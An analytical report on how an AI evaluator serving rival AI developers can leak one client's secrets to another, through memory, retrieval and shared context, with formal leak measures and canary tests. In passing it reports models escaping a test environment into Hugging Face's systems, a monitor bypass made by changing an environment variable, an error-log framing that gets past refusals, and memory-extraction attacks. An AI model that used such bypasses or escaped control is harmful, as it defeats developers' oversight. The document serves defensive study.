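# Information leakage between engagements when one AI evaluator serves competing developers

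## How one AI evaluator comes to hold rival developers' secrets

An AI evaluator is an AI system that tests, audits or monitors another developer's AI system. It writes test prompts, holds long conversations with the system under test, reads the transcripts and grades them. People still do much of this work, at organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable ("frontier") models, but AI systems do a growing share. Good evaluation depends on information that outsiders normally cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

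The problem arises when one evaluator works for competing companies. An engagement is one agreed evaluation for one client developer, from first access to final report and clean-up. Cross-engagement leakage occurs when one client's confidential information affects, without permission, what another client can learn or do, or the evaluator's work for that other client.

Suppose an AI evaluator audits developer A in March and discovers that A's model refuses a dangerous request when a user states it plainly, but complies when the same request looks like an excerpt from an error log. In April, before A has fixed this, the evaluator starts work for A's direct competitor, developer B. If it tries error-log prompts on B's model in the first hour, B gets a better audit, but the evaluator has used something it learned in confidence from A.

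### One engagement, from access to clean-up

The terms of a pilot at OpenAI give a fairly full picture of what a client hands over to an evaluator. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its human staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December 2026, to a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer), selected alignment evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI's safety case documents, which set out its argument that a model is safe enough. An AI evaluator doing the same job would need much the same material.

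The evaluator then designs its tests. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), frameworks such as Anthropic's Petri use one model as an auditor, which takes the target through invented scenarios, and another as a judge, which scores the transcript. Invented scenarios can look contrived, and the target may pick up cues that it is being tested, which gives evaluators a reason to use real records. The paper's method starts from public coding sessions, while Anthropic seeded audits of its Mythos 5 model with curated sessions from inside the company. An outside evaluator that copied Anthropic's approach would put its client's working records into its tests.

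In each run, the auditor model searches for weaknesses in the target model by playing the user, simulating the results of tool calls (the commands an AI agent sends to other software) and continuing the conversation over many turns. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and gave an investigator agent a set of tools to audit them. The most effective tools used auxiliary models to write many different prompts for the target. By the end of such a run, the evaluator holds many prompts and a record of which ones worked, which amounts to a list of weaknesses in developer A's safeguards.

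A judge model then reads the transcripts and scores them. The evaluator writes up its findings for the client, often with a shorter public version from which the client may redact confidential material. Finally, the client withdraws access and someone decides which records to keep. Transluce's announcement covers access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication in some detail but doesn't mention deletion. OpenAI supplies the devices and the workspace, so perhaps most of the material stays on OpenAI's premises. But the terms also let Transluce use some of its own tooling and evaluations, and an evaluator takes its tools to the next client.

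AI systems have been used in real engagements for a while. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Marks and colleagues used autonomous auditing agents to test Claude Opus 4 before its release, though that was a developer examining its own model. Outside evaluators relied heavily on AI in the summer of 2026, after internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The incident was so large that they had to hand substantial analysis to often unreliable AI agents, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

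Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly to apply them consistently across engagements. They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a developer to share directly. The AI system would then have access to information that the human auditor is not allowed to see.

No AI evaluator is publicly known to run whole engagements for rival developers without people. In existing arrangements, people negotiate access and answer for the report, while AI does part of the prompting, reading and scoring. That partial role is enough to make leakage a concern, because the prompts and transcripts contain most of the secrets.

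### Where the information can remain

When the March audit ends, what the evaluator found out about developer A can survive in four places.

- Context is the text a model has before it while producing an answer. During the audit it holds A's documents, the error-log prompts and the replies they drew. It is gone when the session ends, unless something stores it.
- Persistent memory consists of notes, summaries or searchable records that an AI system keeps outside the model and reads in later sessions. A single line, to the effect that error-log framing gets past refusals, would be enough to steer the April audit.
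- The audit log is the stored record of the engagement: prompts, model outputs, tool calls, the evaluator's reasoning and its verdicts. It holds nearly everything, and there are good reasons to keep it, since A may dispute a finding or want the same test again after a fix.
- Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Running an audit does not change them. They change if somebody later trains the model on the audit log, and A's weakness might then persist as a mere inclination to try error-log prompts early.

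An operator can open a memory file or search a log for A's name, but nobody can reliably search a model's weights for information about A, and the weights contain no line of text to delete. A fresh copy of the evaluator, started in April with an empty context and no memory, still has any information about A that is in the weights.

Human evaluators have a similar problem, because they can return every document and still retain tacit knowledge. Charnock and colleagues distinguish this knowledge, such as how a company's engineers understand the weaknesses of their existing systems, from explicit knowledge, such as the details of a model-development process.

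### What a developer wants kept from rivals

The most obvious secret an evaluator holds is what a developer's unreleased models can do. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, saved versions of a model from before its release, since the launch of GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment in which Apollo, an evaluation organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, compared GPT-5.6 with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. A competitor that knew a few weeks ahead what such a model could do might bring forward its own launch or drop a project that the new model would beat. Transluce may not publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

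System prompts are the standing instructions a developer places before the user's input. A coding agent's system prompt might reflect months of trial and error over when the agent may run a command without asking. A rival could copy that prompt in an afternoon, but not a training method. An evaluator may receive the system prompt directly, or the target may output it during a test.

Training methods matter more in the long run. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. METR's assessment three weeks later of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research showed how much this covers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had seen and found most informative,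 and described the redactions as aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

An AI evaluator's main advantage is that it can read all of a developer's training data, but this requires the developer to share the data in bulk. Charnock and colleagues say bulk sharing is the main concern with training data, so letting an assessor look at a sample carries little risk. That limit works for human assessors, who can only read a sample anyway.

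Developer A has to worry about leaks of its unfixed weaknesses. METR found one such weakness in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads from its surroundings) caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors became much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Such a secret loses most of its value once the developer repairs the fault, so developers care a great deal about timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Evaluators are most tempted to reuse this kind of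 secret because a weakness in one company's system is often a good guess at a weakness in another's.

A rival can learn something just from knowing that an evaluation is under way, since developers often call in outside testers shortly before a release. METR (2026) describes how it protects confidential information. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a nonpublic model's capabilities, its evaluation timeline or which developer it comes from, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff learn to watch for calendar entries that appear on the displays outside meeting rooms. They also learn not to confirm that METR does *not* have access to some model, because after a few honest denials others could work out by elimination which models it does have. The policy also asks them not to say that no lab has anything close to a certain capability.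 An AI evaluator that answers questions from several clients could leak information in any of these ways, and its logs could also reveal an evaluation if a file name contains a developer's name and a date.

### Why rivals end up with the same evaluator

A developer could avoid most of this by insisting on an evaluator that works for nobody else, but there are few to choose from. Brundage and colleagues, describing the field in December 2025, found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and that a select few got early or privileged access. Charnock and colleagues also note that few organisations are qualified to work inside a developer. Using AI evaluators may reduce the choice further, because a strong auditor needs a strong underlying model, and the company that supplies and runs that model (the model provider) may itself compete with the client.

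The other reason developers share an evaluator is that nobody could compare results if each had its own tester, with its own prompts and standard for passing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, along with nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, after the companies had approved what it could disclose. Access to all four let METR observe that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. It also meant that one organisation held confidential material from four competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried testing each other's systems instead, but this gives a rival direct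 access, which is poorly suited to an unreleased checkpoint or an unfixed flaw.

By late 2026 the overlap had become closer and more continuous. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) put the team at six people. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

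OpenAI's assessors will have access to material ranging from model checkpoints and source code to training data and monitoring systems, with each assessor getting what its task requires, according to the company's list as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results), and may sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI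 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access was far narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Narrower access weakens the assessment but also reduces the amount of confidential information an assessor could leak.

METR's work over the year resembles the example of developers A and B, except that the evaluators were people. In March it found holes in Anthropic's agent monitoring. Later in the year it stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and it has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to do so again. Nothing suggests that METR carried confidential information from one engagement to the other, and it has since described the environment-variable flaw publicly. Still, a researcher who has seen one monitoring system fail in a particular way will probably look for that failure in the next one, which is much of what a client wants from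 an experienced tester.

Goodfire's position is different because its ties to both companies involve money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, nineteen months before Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over the company. Mowshowitz adds a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Bak-Coleman's complaint is about biased findings. A shareholding does not by itself give a competitor access to secrets, but it does give the competitor a reason to talk to the evaluator regularly, which most evaluation contracts would try to avoid.

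### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no public case of an AI evaluator passing one developer's confidential information to another. The nearest published incidents are outside attacks on METR, which is an organisation of people rather than an AI. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole an API key, which lets software call a model, and used a large amount of credit on public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR counted both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* adds that the attackers are not believed to have reached any sensitive information, and that the theft went unnoticed for weeks.

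The lack of known cases is weak evidence that evaluators do not leak, because a leak can be hard to detect. A stolen API key can at least show up as charges on the owner's bill. But if an evaluator that worked for developer A in March opens its April audit of developer B with error-log prompts, B sees only a thorough test, and A has no view of that audit. Even the people who run the evaluator may not know whether the prompts came from the March engagement or whether the model would have thought of them anyway.

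## What counts as a leak and how to test for one

If an evaluator opens developer B's audit with error-log prompts a month after working on developer A's model, it may be leaking A's secret, or it may just be good at testing. The difference depends on what it carried over from A.

### Skill, general finding and secret

An evaluator can improve its general skills during an engagement. After auditing A, it might write scenarios that look less contrived, or check a verdict against the transcript before reporting it. These improvements have little to do with A's model in particular.

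An attributable secret, at the other extreme, is a fact about one identifiable client, such as the error-log weakness in A's unreleased model. Passing that on to B would clearly breach A's confidence.

It is disputable whether the evaluator may use a general finding from A's model at B. For example, the finding that error-log prompts often get past refusals names no company and is probably true of several companies' models, but the evaluator learned it through confidential access to A's model.

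One view is that an evaluator should use what it found while auditing developer A when it audits developer B. Ignoring the finding would give B a worse audit, and B's users would bear the risk. Nobody expects a human tester to forget how the last system failed, and developer A probably benefited in the same way from what the evaluator had learned at earlier clients.

The opposing view is that the finding is still A's secret, even with A's name removed. The evaluator could discover it only because A gave it access to an unreleased model. If the evaluator has few clients, B's staff can guess where the idea came from and try the same prompts on A's public products before A has fixed the fault. Developers who expect this will give evaluators less access. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a comparable hypothetical case,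 in which a laboratory's AI assistant learns one scientist's preferred methods and parameters and writes them into a "playbook" that the whole research group shares. The playbook only lists useful techniques, but a colleague who asks about the group's activities may learn from it about the scientist's unpublished work.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many clients the finding could have come from and whether A has fixed the fault. Using a trick reveals very little about A if it worked on ten developers' models and all ten have since fixed them, but a trick that comes from a single audit last month is close to a secret.

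### The strict definition: noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, an unambiguous definition from computer security. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. For an evaluator, this means developer B's view of its own engagement must be the same whatever developer A's secrets are.

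Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* give a simple definition of non-interference for a single program. Let Y = f(X, Z), where X is A's secrets, Z is everything B supplies, and Y is what B sees. A's secrets do not interfere with B if f(X₀, Z) = f(X₁, Z) for every Z and every pair of possible secrets X₀ and X₁.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates the original definition in terms of actions. A tester deletes ("purges") the actions of the party that must not interfere from the full sequence of everyone's actions, then runs the system again. The system is secure if the other party gets the same output both times. For an evaluator, the test compares B's audit as it happened with how it would have gone if the evaluator had never worked for A.

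An evaluator that learns from its work fails Rushby's version almost by definition. Even if it learned only a better way of writing scenarios at A, B sees different scenarios as a result. The Purdue version is slightly less strict because it keeps A's audit and changes only the secret, so a lesson can pass if it would have been the same whatever A's weaknesses were. But an evaluator mostly learns which tests to keep by seeing which ones succeed, and that depends on the weaknesses of the model it is testing.

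An evaluator that starts every engagement from the same state passes the test. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that an AI agent that resets after each task trivially satisfies rules on the scope and deletion of stored information, because it keeps nothing. But an evaluator that resets can't use what it learned in earlier engagements to help later clients.

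Noninterference also rules out some systems that people need. Purdue's slides give the example of a password checker, which has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so every rejection reveals a little about the real password. Rushby handles permitted exceptions with a trusted "downgrader", a component that information must pass through to move from a more secret level to a less secret one. In an evaluation organisation, this could be a person who removes identifying details from A's finding and gets A's consent before the finding enters a shared library of tests. The formal model can guarantee that nothing bypasses that person, but it doesn't settle what they should let through.

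A looser definition, nondeducibility, counts information as flowing only if the observer can rule something out. The Purdue slides show why this is too weak with an example in which a user requests letters from a secret file and gets the true letter with 99.9% probability and a random one otherwise. The user can never rule out any letter, so the system passes, although nearly the whole file has leaked. An evaluator that usually, but not always, reused A's weakness would also pass.

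The 1982 definition is also hard to apply to language models because it assumes a deterministic system, as Ryan explains in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, and leaves out probability and timing. A language model normally samples its output at random, so two runs of B's audit will differ even if A never existed. The natural fix is to compare how often B would see each outcome instead of requiring identical output.

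Strict guarantees for software built on language models are starting to appear. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for every agent that a programmer can write in its small formal language. The guarantee covers the code that calls the model, so it would not help if training had already put A's secrets into the weights. The paper also criticises an earlier defence, FIDES, which tracks secret data but ignores how that data affects which steps a program takes. That gap matters in the error-log case, where the secret affects only which test the evaluator runs first and the evaluator need not copy any of A's text.

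### Measuring a leak in bits

A graded measure can distinguish a faint hint from a full disclosure. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, measures a leak by how much more accurate an observer's belief about a secret becomes after the observer sees what a system does and updates by Bayes' rule. If the observer gave the truth a probability of p before and q afterwards, the leak is log₂(q/p) bits, so each doubling of the probability is one bit.

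Suppose B's staff think there is a 10% chance that A's model has the error-log weakness. They also know that the evaluator opens an audit with error-log prompts 60% of the time if it saw them succeed at A, and 5% of the time otherwise.

| What B sees | Probability if A has the weakness | Probability if A does not | B's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-log prompts come first | 60% | 5% | 57% |
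| Another test comes first | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |

The 57% comes from comparing the two ways B could see error-log prompts first. The chance that A has the weakness and the evaluator opens with these prompts is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The chance that A does not have it and the evaluator opens with them anyway is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The first case makes up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%, of the total. If A does have the weakness, B has gained log₂(0.57/0.10), or about 2.5 bits, though the evaluator never mentioned A.

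Measuring a leak by how much the observer's uncertainty falls goes wrong here. B started out fairly confident that A had no such weakness and is now close to fifty-fifty. B's uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy, has risen from 0.47 to 0.99 bits, so the measured leak would be negative just when B had learned the most. Clarkson and colleagues found the same problem with an attacker who is 98% sure of a password and wrong. When the system rejects the guess, the attacker becomes better informed but less certain.

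The size of the leak also depends on whether it is measured for a single audit or averaged over all the audits that could have happened. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, call these the dynamic and static perspectives. In the example, the average is only about 0.13 bits, because error-log prompts come first in about one audit in ten. Smith (2011) surveys another measure, based on the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. On that measure, B's average chance rises only from 90% to 91.5%. Averages like these help in deciding beforehand whether to hire the evaluator, but they understate the leak if B happens to see the 2.5-bit version.

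The same arithmetic helps with the disputed middle category. Suppose B knows that the evaluator has also worked for two other rivals, each with its own 10% chance of having the weakness, and that if the attack had succeeded at any of the three, the evaluator would open with it 60% of the time. Seeing the attack first then raises B's estimate for A to only about 30%. A general finding is harder to attribute when the evaluator has more clients, which supports the first view in the dispute for an evaluator with many clients and the second for one with few.

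An evaluator could in principle limit how confidently B can infer A's secrets. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describes a system that rejects a query if the answer would leave an attacker assigning more than 15% probability to the true secret. Since a rejection can also reveal something, the system has to check the limit against every possible secret, not only the real one. An evaluator would face the same problem. If it dropped error-log prompts from its standard tests only when they had worked at A, B could infer from their absence that they had worked there.

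The 60%, the 5% and B's initial 10% are assumptions, because nobody has these numbers for a real evaluator. B's staff would also learn much less if they did not know that the evaluator had worked for A. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests, as a direction for research, labelling each of an AI agent's outputs with an estimate of how much information it carries about a protected input. Clarkson and colleagues prove that the bits from successive observations add up, so an audit with hundreds of tests gives B hundreds of chances to learn a little more. The number of bits also doesn't measure commercial value, since a single bit could reveal whether a competitor will release a model this month.

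### Whether the flow fits the terms

Measuring a leak in bits also doesn't show whether B was entitled to the information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses that question. She developed it for public surveillance in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and tied privacy to the norms of the setting in which information changes hands. In this theory, a flow of information isn't wrong in itself, but it is a violation if it breaks the norms under which people shared the information.

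Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, judges an information flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions on passing it on (the "transmission principle"). She was writing about personal information, but the theory extends fairly well to companies because an evaluation contract can set out all five.

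When the evaluator reports the error-log weakness to A's safety team, the subject is A's model, the type of information is an unfixed flaw, and the condition is that the team uses it for repairs and keeps it confidential. Sending the same report to B changes only the recipient, but that makes the flow a violation. If A repairs the flaw and agrees that the evaluator may add error-log prompts to its standard tests, the flow to B is acceptable, even though B's audit now depends on what happened at A. This flow would fail the purge test unless the policy included an exception. A hint that reveals a tenth of a bit is still a violation if A forbade it.

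The weakness of the approach is that somebody has to supply the norms. Researchers have taken them from legislation or from surveys of what people consider appropriate (*Privacy Conductor*, 2026). An evaluator would look to its contract, but a contract that protects only "confidential information" may not settle whether a general finding qualifies. Nissenbaum identifies a similar problem with inferred data, where the norms that govern the original records may not be enough for what somebody infers from them. A general finding is such an inference, drawn from A's transcripts. She also treats the purposes of a setting as central and accepts that people dispute them. Evaluation is supposed to make AI systems safer, which favours reusing findings, but it works only if developers grant access, which favours keeping them confidential. The parties could avoid this dispute by writing a rule into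 the contract, for example that the evaluator may reuse a finding once A has fixed the fault or once the evaluator has seen the same fault at two other clients.

It would be risky to leave this judgement to the evaluator. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in office work, found that models grasp broad organisational boundaries but struggle with finer decisions about who may receive what. Mireshghallah (2025), in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, reported that in half the cases where GPT-4, now an old model, revealed a secret, it had acknowledged the need for privacy. Neither result concerns AI evaluators, but deciding whether a test idea belongs to A requires at least as fine a distinction as deciding what to leave out of an email.

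### A paired test with canaries

Rushby's comparison can be run as an experiment. Testers can plant a canary, a unique made-up fact whose appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. They would use a stand-in for developer A, since a real developer is unlikely to offer its secrets for a test.

1. Build two versions of A that differ only in whether the model has the error-log weakness. The models with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* show that researchers can plant such things. Put the same canaries in both versions: an invented project name in the documents, an odd phrase in the system prompt, a made-up benchmark score.
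2. Give copies of the evaluator three different histories. One copy has never worked for A, one has audited the version of A without the weakness, and one has audited the version with it. Whatever would normally survive an engagement, such as memory files or retraining, must survive here too.
3. Have each copy audit the same B, with the same instructions and time limit, and repeat this many times.
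4. Search everything B receives for the canaries, including paraphrases and translations. Then compare the order of the tests, the time spent on each kind of attack and the verdicts. For the verdicts, it helps to have every copy grade one fixed set of transcripts, because otherwise different tests will produce different grades.
5. Add some runs in which the testers deliberately paste A's notes into the evaluator's context. If the comparison misses even that leak, its other results mean nothing.

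Using three histories separates general skill from confidential information. If the copy with no history audits B differently from the copy that audited the sound version of A, the evaluator has gained something from experience, which the contract may well allow. If the two copies that audited A differ in how they audit B, B's audit depends on whether A had the weakness.

The testers should also inspect the evaluator's context before each call to the model. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) argues that grading answers cannot detect whether a model has seen forbidden information, because the model may give an acceptable answer anyway. Liu's work concerns personal assistants, but the argument also applies to evaluators. If a canary is in the evaluator's context during B's audit, a barrier has failed, even if nothing reaches B. The check works less well on stored summaries that combine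 facts from several audiences, which Liu found could not be checked fact by fact. Liu withheld such summaries from everyone but the assistant's owner.

Canaries are good at catching copied text. If A's invented project name appears in B's report, coincidence is a very poor explanation. But a memory note reading "try error-log framing early" contains no canary, and neither does an inclination that the evaluator acquired in training. It could drop every name and number from A's engagement and still open B's audit with A's weakness. (Whether outsiders can detect that a model trained on particular data is a separate problem, which belongs with no-training guarantees.)

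One remedy is to plant a weakness unusual enough to serve as a canary. For example, the stand-in for A might comply with dangerous requests only when they are written as a tide table. A competent tester would rarely try that unprompted, so even two or three appearances at B would be strong evidence of a leak. But the evaluator also has less reason to expect such an unusual weakness at B. It may be more likely to reuse an ordinary one, such as error-log framing, and that is harder to tell apart from skill.

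### What a null result shows

If no canary turns up in 50 independent runs, the leak rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so 300 clean runs lower it to about 1%. At that rate, an evaluator with 100 engagements a year could still have about one leak annually.

For changes in behaviour, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If error-log prompts come first 60% of the time instead of 5%, the change is easy to see with 20 runs for each history, because the testers would expect about 12 cases instead of 1. A rise from 5% to 10% is much harder to detect, and takes roughly 435 runs for each history to have an 80% chance of detection at the conventional 5% significance level. Yet even with this smaller rise, seeing error-log prompts first would raise B's estimate from 10% to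 18%, which A might care about a lot. Testers could fit in more runs by stopping each audit after the first few prompts, but they would miss anything that showed up later. They should also decide in advance which comparisons matter, since among fifty measures a few will differ by chance.

More runs of such a test cannot prove noninterference, because, as Ryan points out, proving it for a black box would take exhaustive testing, which is impossible. He also notes that noninterference concerns how possible runs relate to one another, so it is not a property of any single run. Even if B handed over its whole audit log, A usually could not tell from that alone whether the evaluator would have behaved differently without A's history.

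A system's design can also produce a zero, which makes the number of runs less important. Liu reports that no forbidden fact entered the context in any of 79 synthetic scenarios. Liu's software excludes each forbidden item by a fixed rule before the model runs, so this result is guaranteed if the software identifies the audience correctly and applies the rule everywhere. The scenarios mainly check whether the software was programmed correctly. By contrast, if 79 random trials of an unpredictable model produced no leaks, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. When an evaluator's memory or weights have changed since A's engagement, testers have only this statistical kind of evidence, and it applies only to the version, memory settings and kinds of secret they tried.

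## Leaks through memory and shared context

An AI evaluator that keeps notes between engagements can pass information about developer A's weakness to developer B without anyone deciding to share it. The evaluator writes a note after A's audit, software indexes it, a search during B's audit finds it, and the evaluator acts on it. No published study appears to have measured this leakage in an AI evaluator. Most of the relevant experiments concern assistants that remember facts about their users, so their measurements apply only partly to evaluators.

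### What goes into memory after A's audit

The raw transcript is the fullest record, with every prompt and reply. A summary is shorter, and a model usually writes it. The shortest record is a reusable lesson, such as "if a coding agent refuses a direct request, present it as an excerpt from an error log", which contains the evaluator's most valuable finding in one line.

Some agents already keep records like these. The agents in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) store past requests with their solutions, and consider a new pair for storage only if the solution ran successfully. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin had a model summarise each conversation with a simulated user. They also tried Mem0, a memory system in which a model extracts individual facts and decides whether to add, change or delete entries.

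An evaluator that remembers what worked, as is sensible for most agents, collects A's weaknesses, because a test works when A's safeguards fail. Bhattarai and Vu criticize agents in general for recording whatever improves their performance, with no mechanism for telling shareable information from sensitive information.

Summaries can also contain things the client never said. Kaneko and colleagues instructed the summarising model to record only the user's own statements, but it sometimes recorded the assistant's guesses as well. Wrong guesses carried over from earlier conversations were rare, appearing in about 3% of responses, but when the user did not challenge one, it went into the next summary 65% of the time. An evaluator might similarly store a wrong guess about A's training method because A's staff did not challenge it, and could later repeat it to B.

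### How a search during B's audit finds A's note

To make notes searchable, an embedding model converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the evaluator needs advice during B's audit, the software converts its question into a vector q and compares it with the vector m of every stored note, typically by cosine similarity:

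cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The software returns the notes with the highest scores. In one version of their experiment, Kaneko and colleagues retrieved five past conversations at every turn. The agents in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* retrieved three or four records per request.

The formula takes no account of who owns a note. This matters because A and B both sell coding agents, which do the same jobs and fail in similar ways, so notes about them are likely to resemble each other. If the evaluator asks what to try after B's agent refuses to delete a backup, the note about A's agent and the error log matches the query closely. Ownership might hardly matter if the clients were a coding company and a hospital booking service, because their notes would rarely be similar.

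The start of an engagement is probably the riskiest time. On the first day of B's audit, the evaluator has no notes about B. If all clients share one store, a search that always returns the five best matches will return five notes from other clients' engagements, however poorly they match.

Removing A's name from the note doesn't help much and can make matters worse. In a toy example, each vector has only three numbers: how much the text concerns refusals, how much it concerns disguised requests, and which company it is about (negative for A, positive for B, zero for neither). Real vectors are far longer, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings.

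| Text | Vector | Similarity to the evaluator's question |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's question during B's audit | (3, 2, 1) | |
| A's note, with A's name | (3, 2, −1) | 0.86 |
| The same note without A's name | (3, 2, 0) | 0.96 |

Removing A's name makes the note a better match for B's situation, because the name was the only difference between them. A filter that looks for A's name would also no longer catch the note. The note still contains the secret that error-log framing gets past refusals. Rewriting the note as "try unusual formats" would remove the secret too, but would leave the evaluator little to reuse.

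### Once the note is in the prompt

The software pastes the retrieved notes into the evaluator's prompt, usually between its standing instructions and the current question. The evaluator might then copy a phrase from A's note into B's report, which a search for canaries would probably catch. It might instead try error-log prompts first without mentioning A.

The note could also subtly affect the evaluator's questions. If the evaluator asks B's engineers whether they strip timestamps from log excerpts before their safety filter reads them, the engineers could infer that somebody else's filter had trouble with log excerpts. Kaneko and colleagues found many such presuppositions in ordinary conversations, where nobody was trying to extract anything. With memory switched on, 38% of the assistant's responses stated, presupposed or asked the user to confirm a personal detail that came only from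 an earlier conversation.

When the test succeeds at B, the evaluator stores a second note, "error-log framing worked on a coding agent," labeled as a lesson from B's engagement and dated April. If A later asks for its records back, deleting the March note leaves the April one in place.

Kaneko and colleagues measured a similar loop within a single user's memory, where each mention of an attribute made later mentions more likely. When they removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's responses, users' new disclosures of those attributes over the next ten conversations fell by about twice as much as the effect on the very next message would predict.

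Someone could also deliberately question the evaluator to extract what it remembers. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tested this on two agents built on GPT-4o, one for health records and one for online shopping, each with 200 past user requests in its memory. The attacker could only send ordinary requests, and with 30 of them obtained 50 of the stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

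The searches had brought only 55 records into the health agent's prompt and 27 into the shopping agent's. Almost every record that reached a prompt therefore leaked, and the others stayed private because the searches never found them. Larger memories generally leaked more records (the health agent leaked 31 from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500), as did searches that returned more records at a time.

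GPT-4o is an old model by now, and neither agent kept different users' records apart. The paper acknowledges that doing so would have limited the attack. At an AI evaluator, the questions could come from B's staff or from B's model, since the evaluator reads everything that model writes. Separating users' memories doesn't stop every such attack. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), an attack through an agent's external tools extracted up to 80% of stored records despite memory isolation.

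### One agent or one session for several clients

An evaluator without persistent memory can still leak information if one running agent handles both engagements. Large evaluations often need a coordinating agent that plans the work, assigns tasks to sub-agents and reads their results. Suppose one coordinator manages A's and B's audits in the same week. It reads that prompts formatted as error logs worked on A, then tells a sub-agent working on B to begin with text in log format. The sub-agent has never seen A's files, and its records contain only an ordinary instruction.

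Marking A's material as confidential in the coordinator's prompt protects it only weakly. A label such as "for developer A only" may influence the model, but it doesn't prevent the model from using what follows. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a language model processes all the text in its prompt in the same way, with no reliable internal record of where each piece came from. They were mainly concerned with attackers who disguise commands as data, but the point also applies to confidentiality.

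Their alternative is for software outside the model to label each piece of information and check the label before every transfer. With one label per client, nothing labelled A could go to B. Anything the coordinator wrote after reading both clients' material would have to carry both labels, so it could go to neither client. The double label is inconvenient but accurate, because nobody can tell which parts of the coordinator's plan for B depend on A's material.

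Sub-agents often exchange work through shared files, which are easy to overlook. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) surveyed the security of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. They warn that malicious material can persist across sessions and agents through shared files or reused tool registries (lists of the tools an agent may call).

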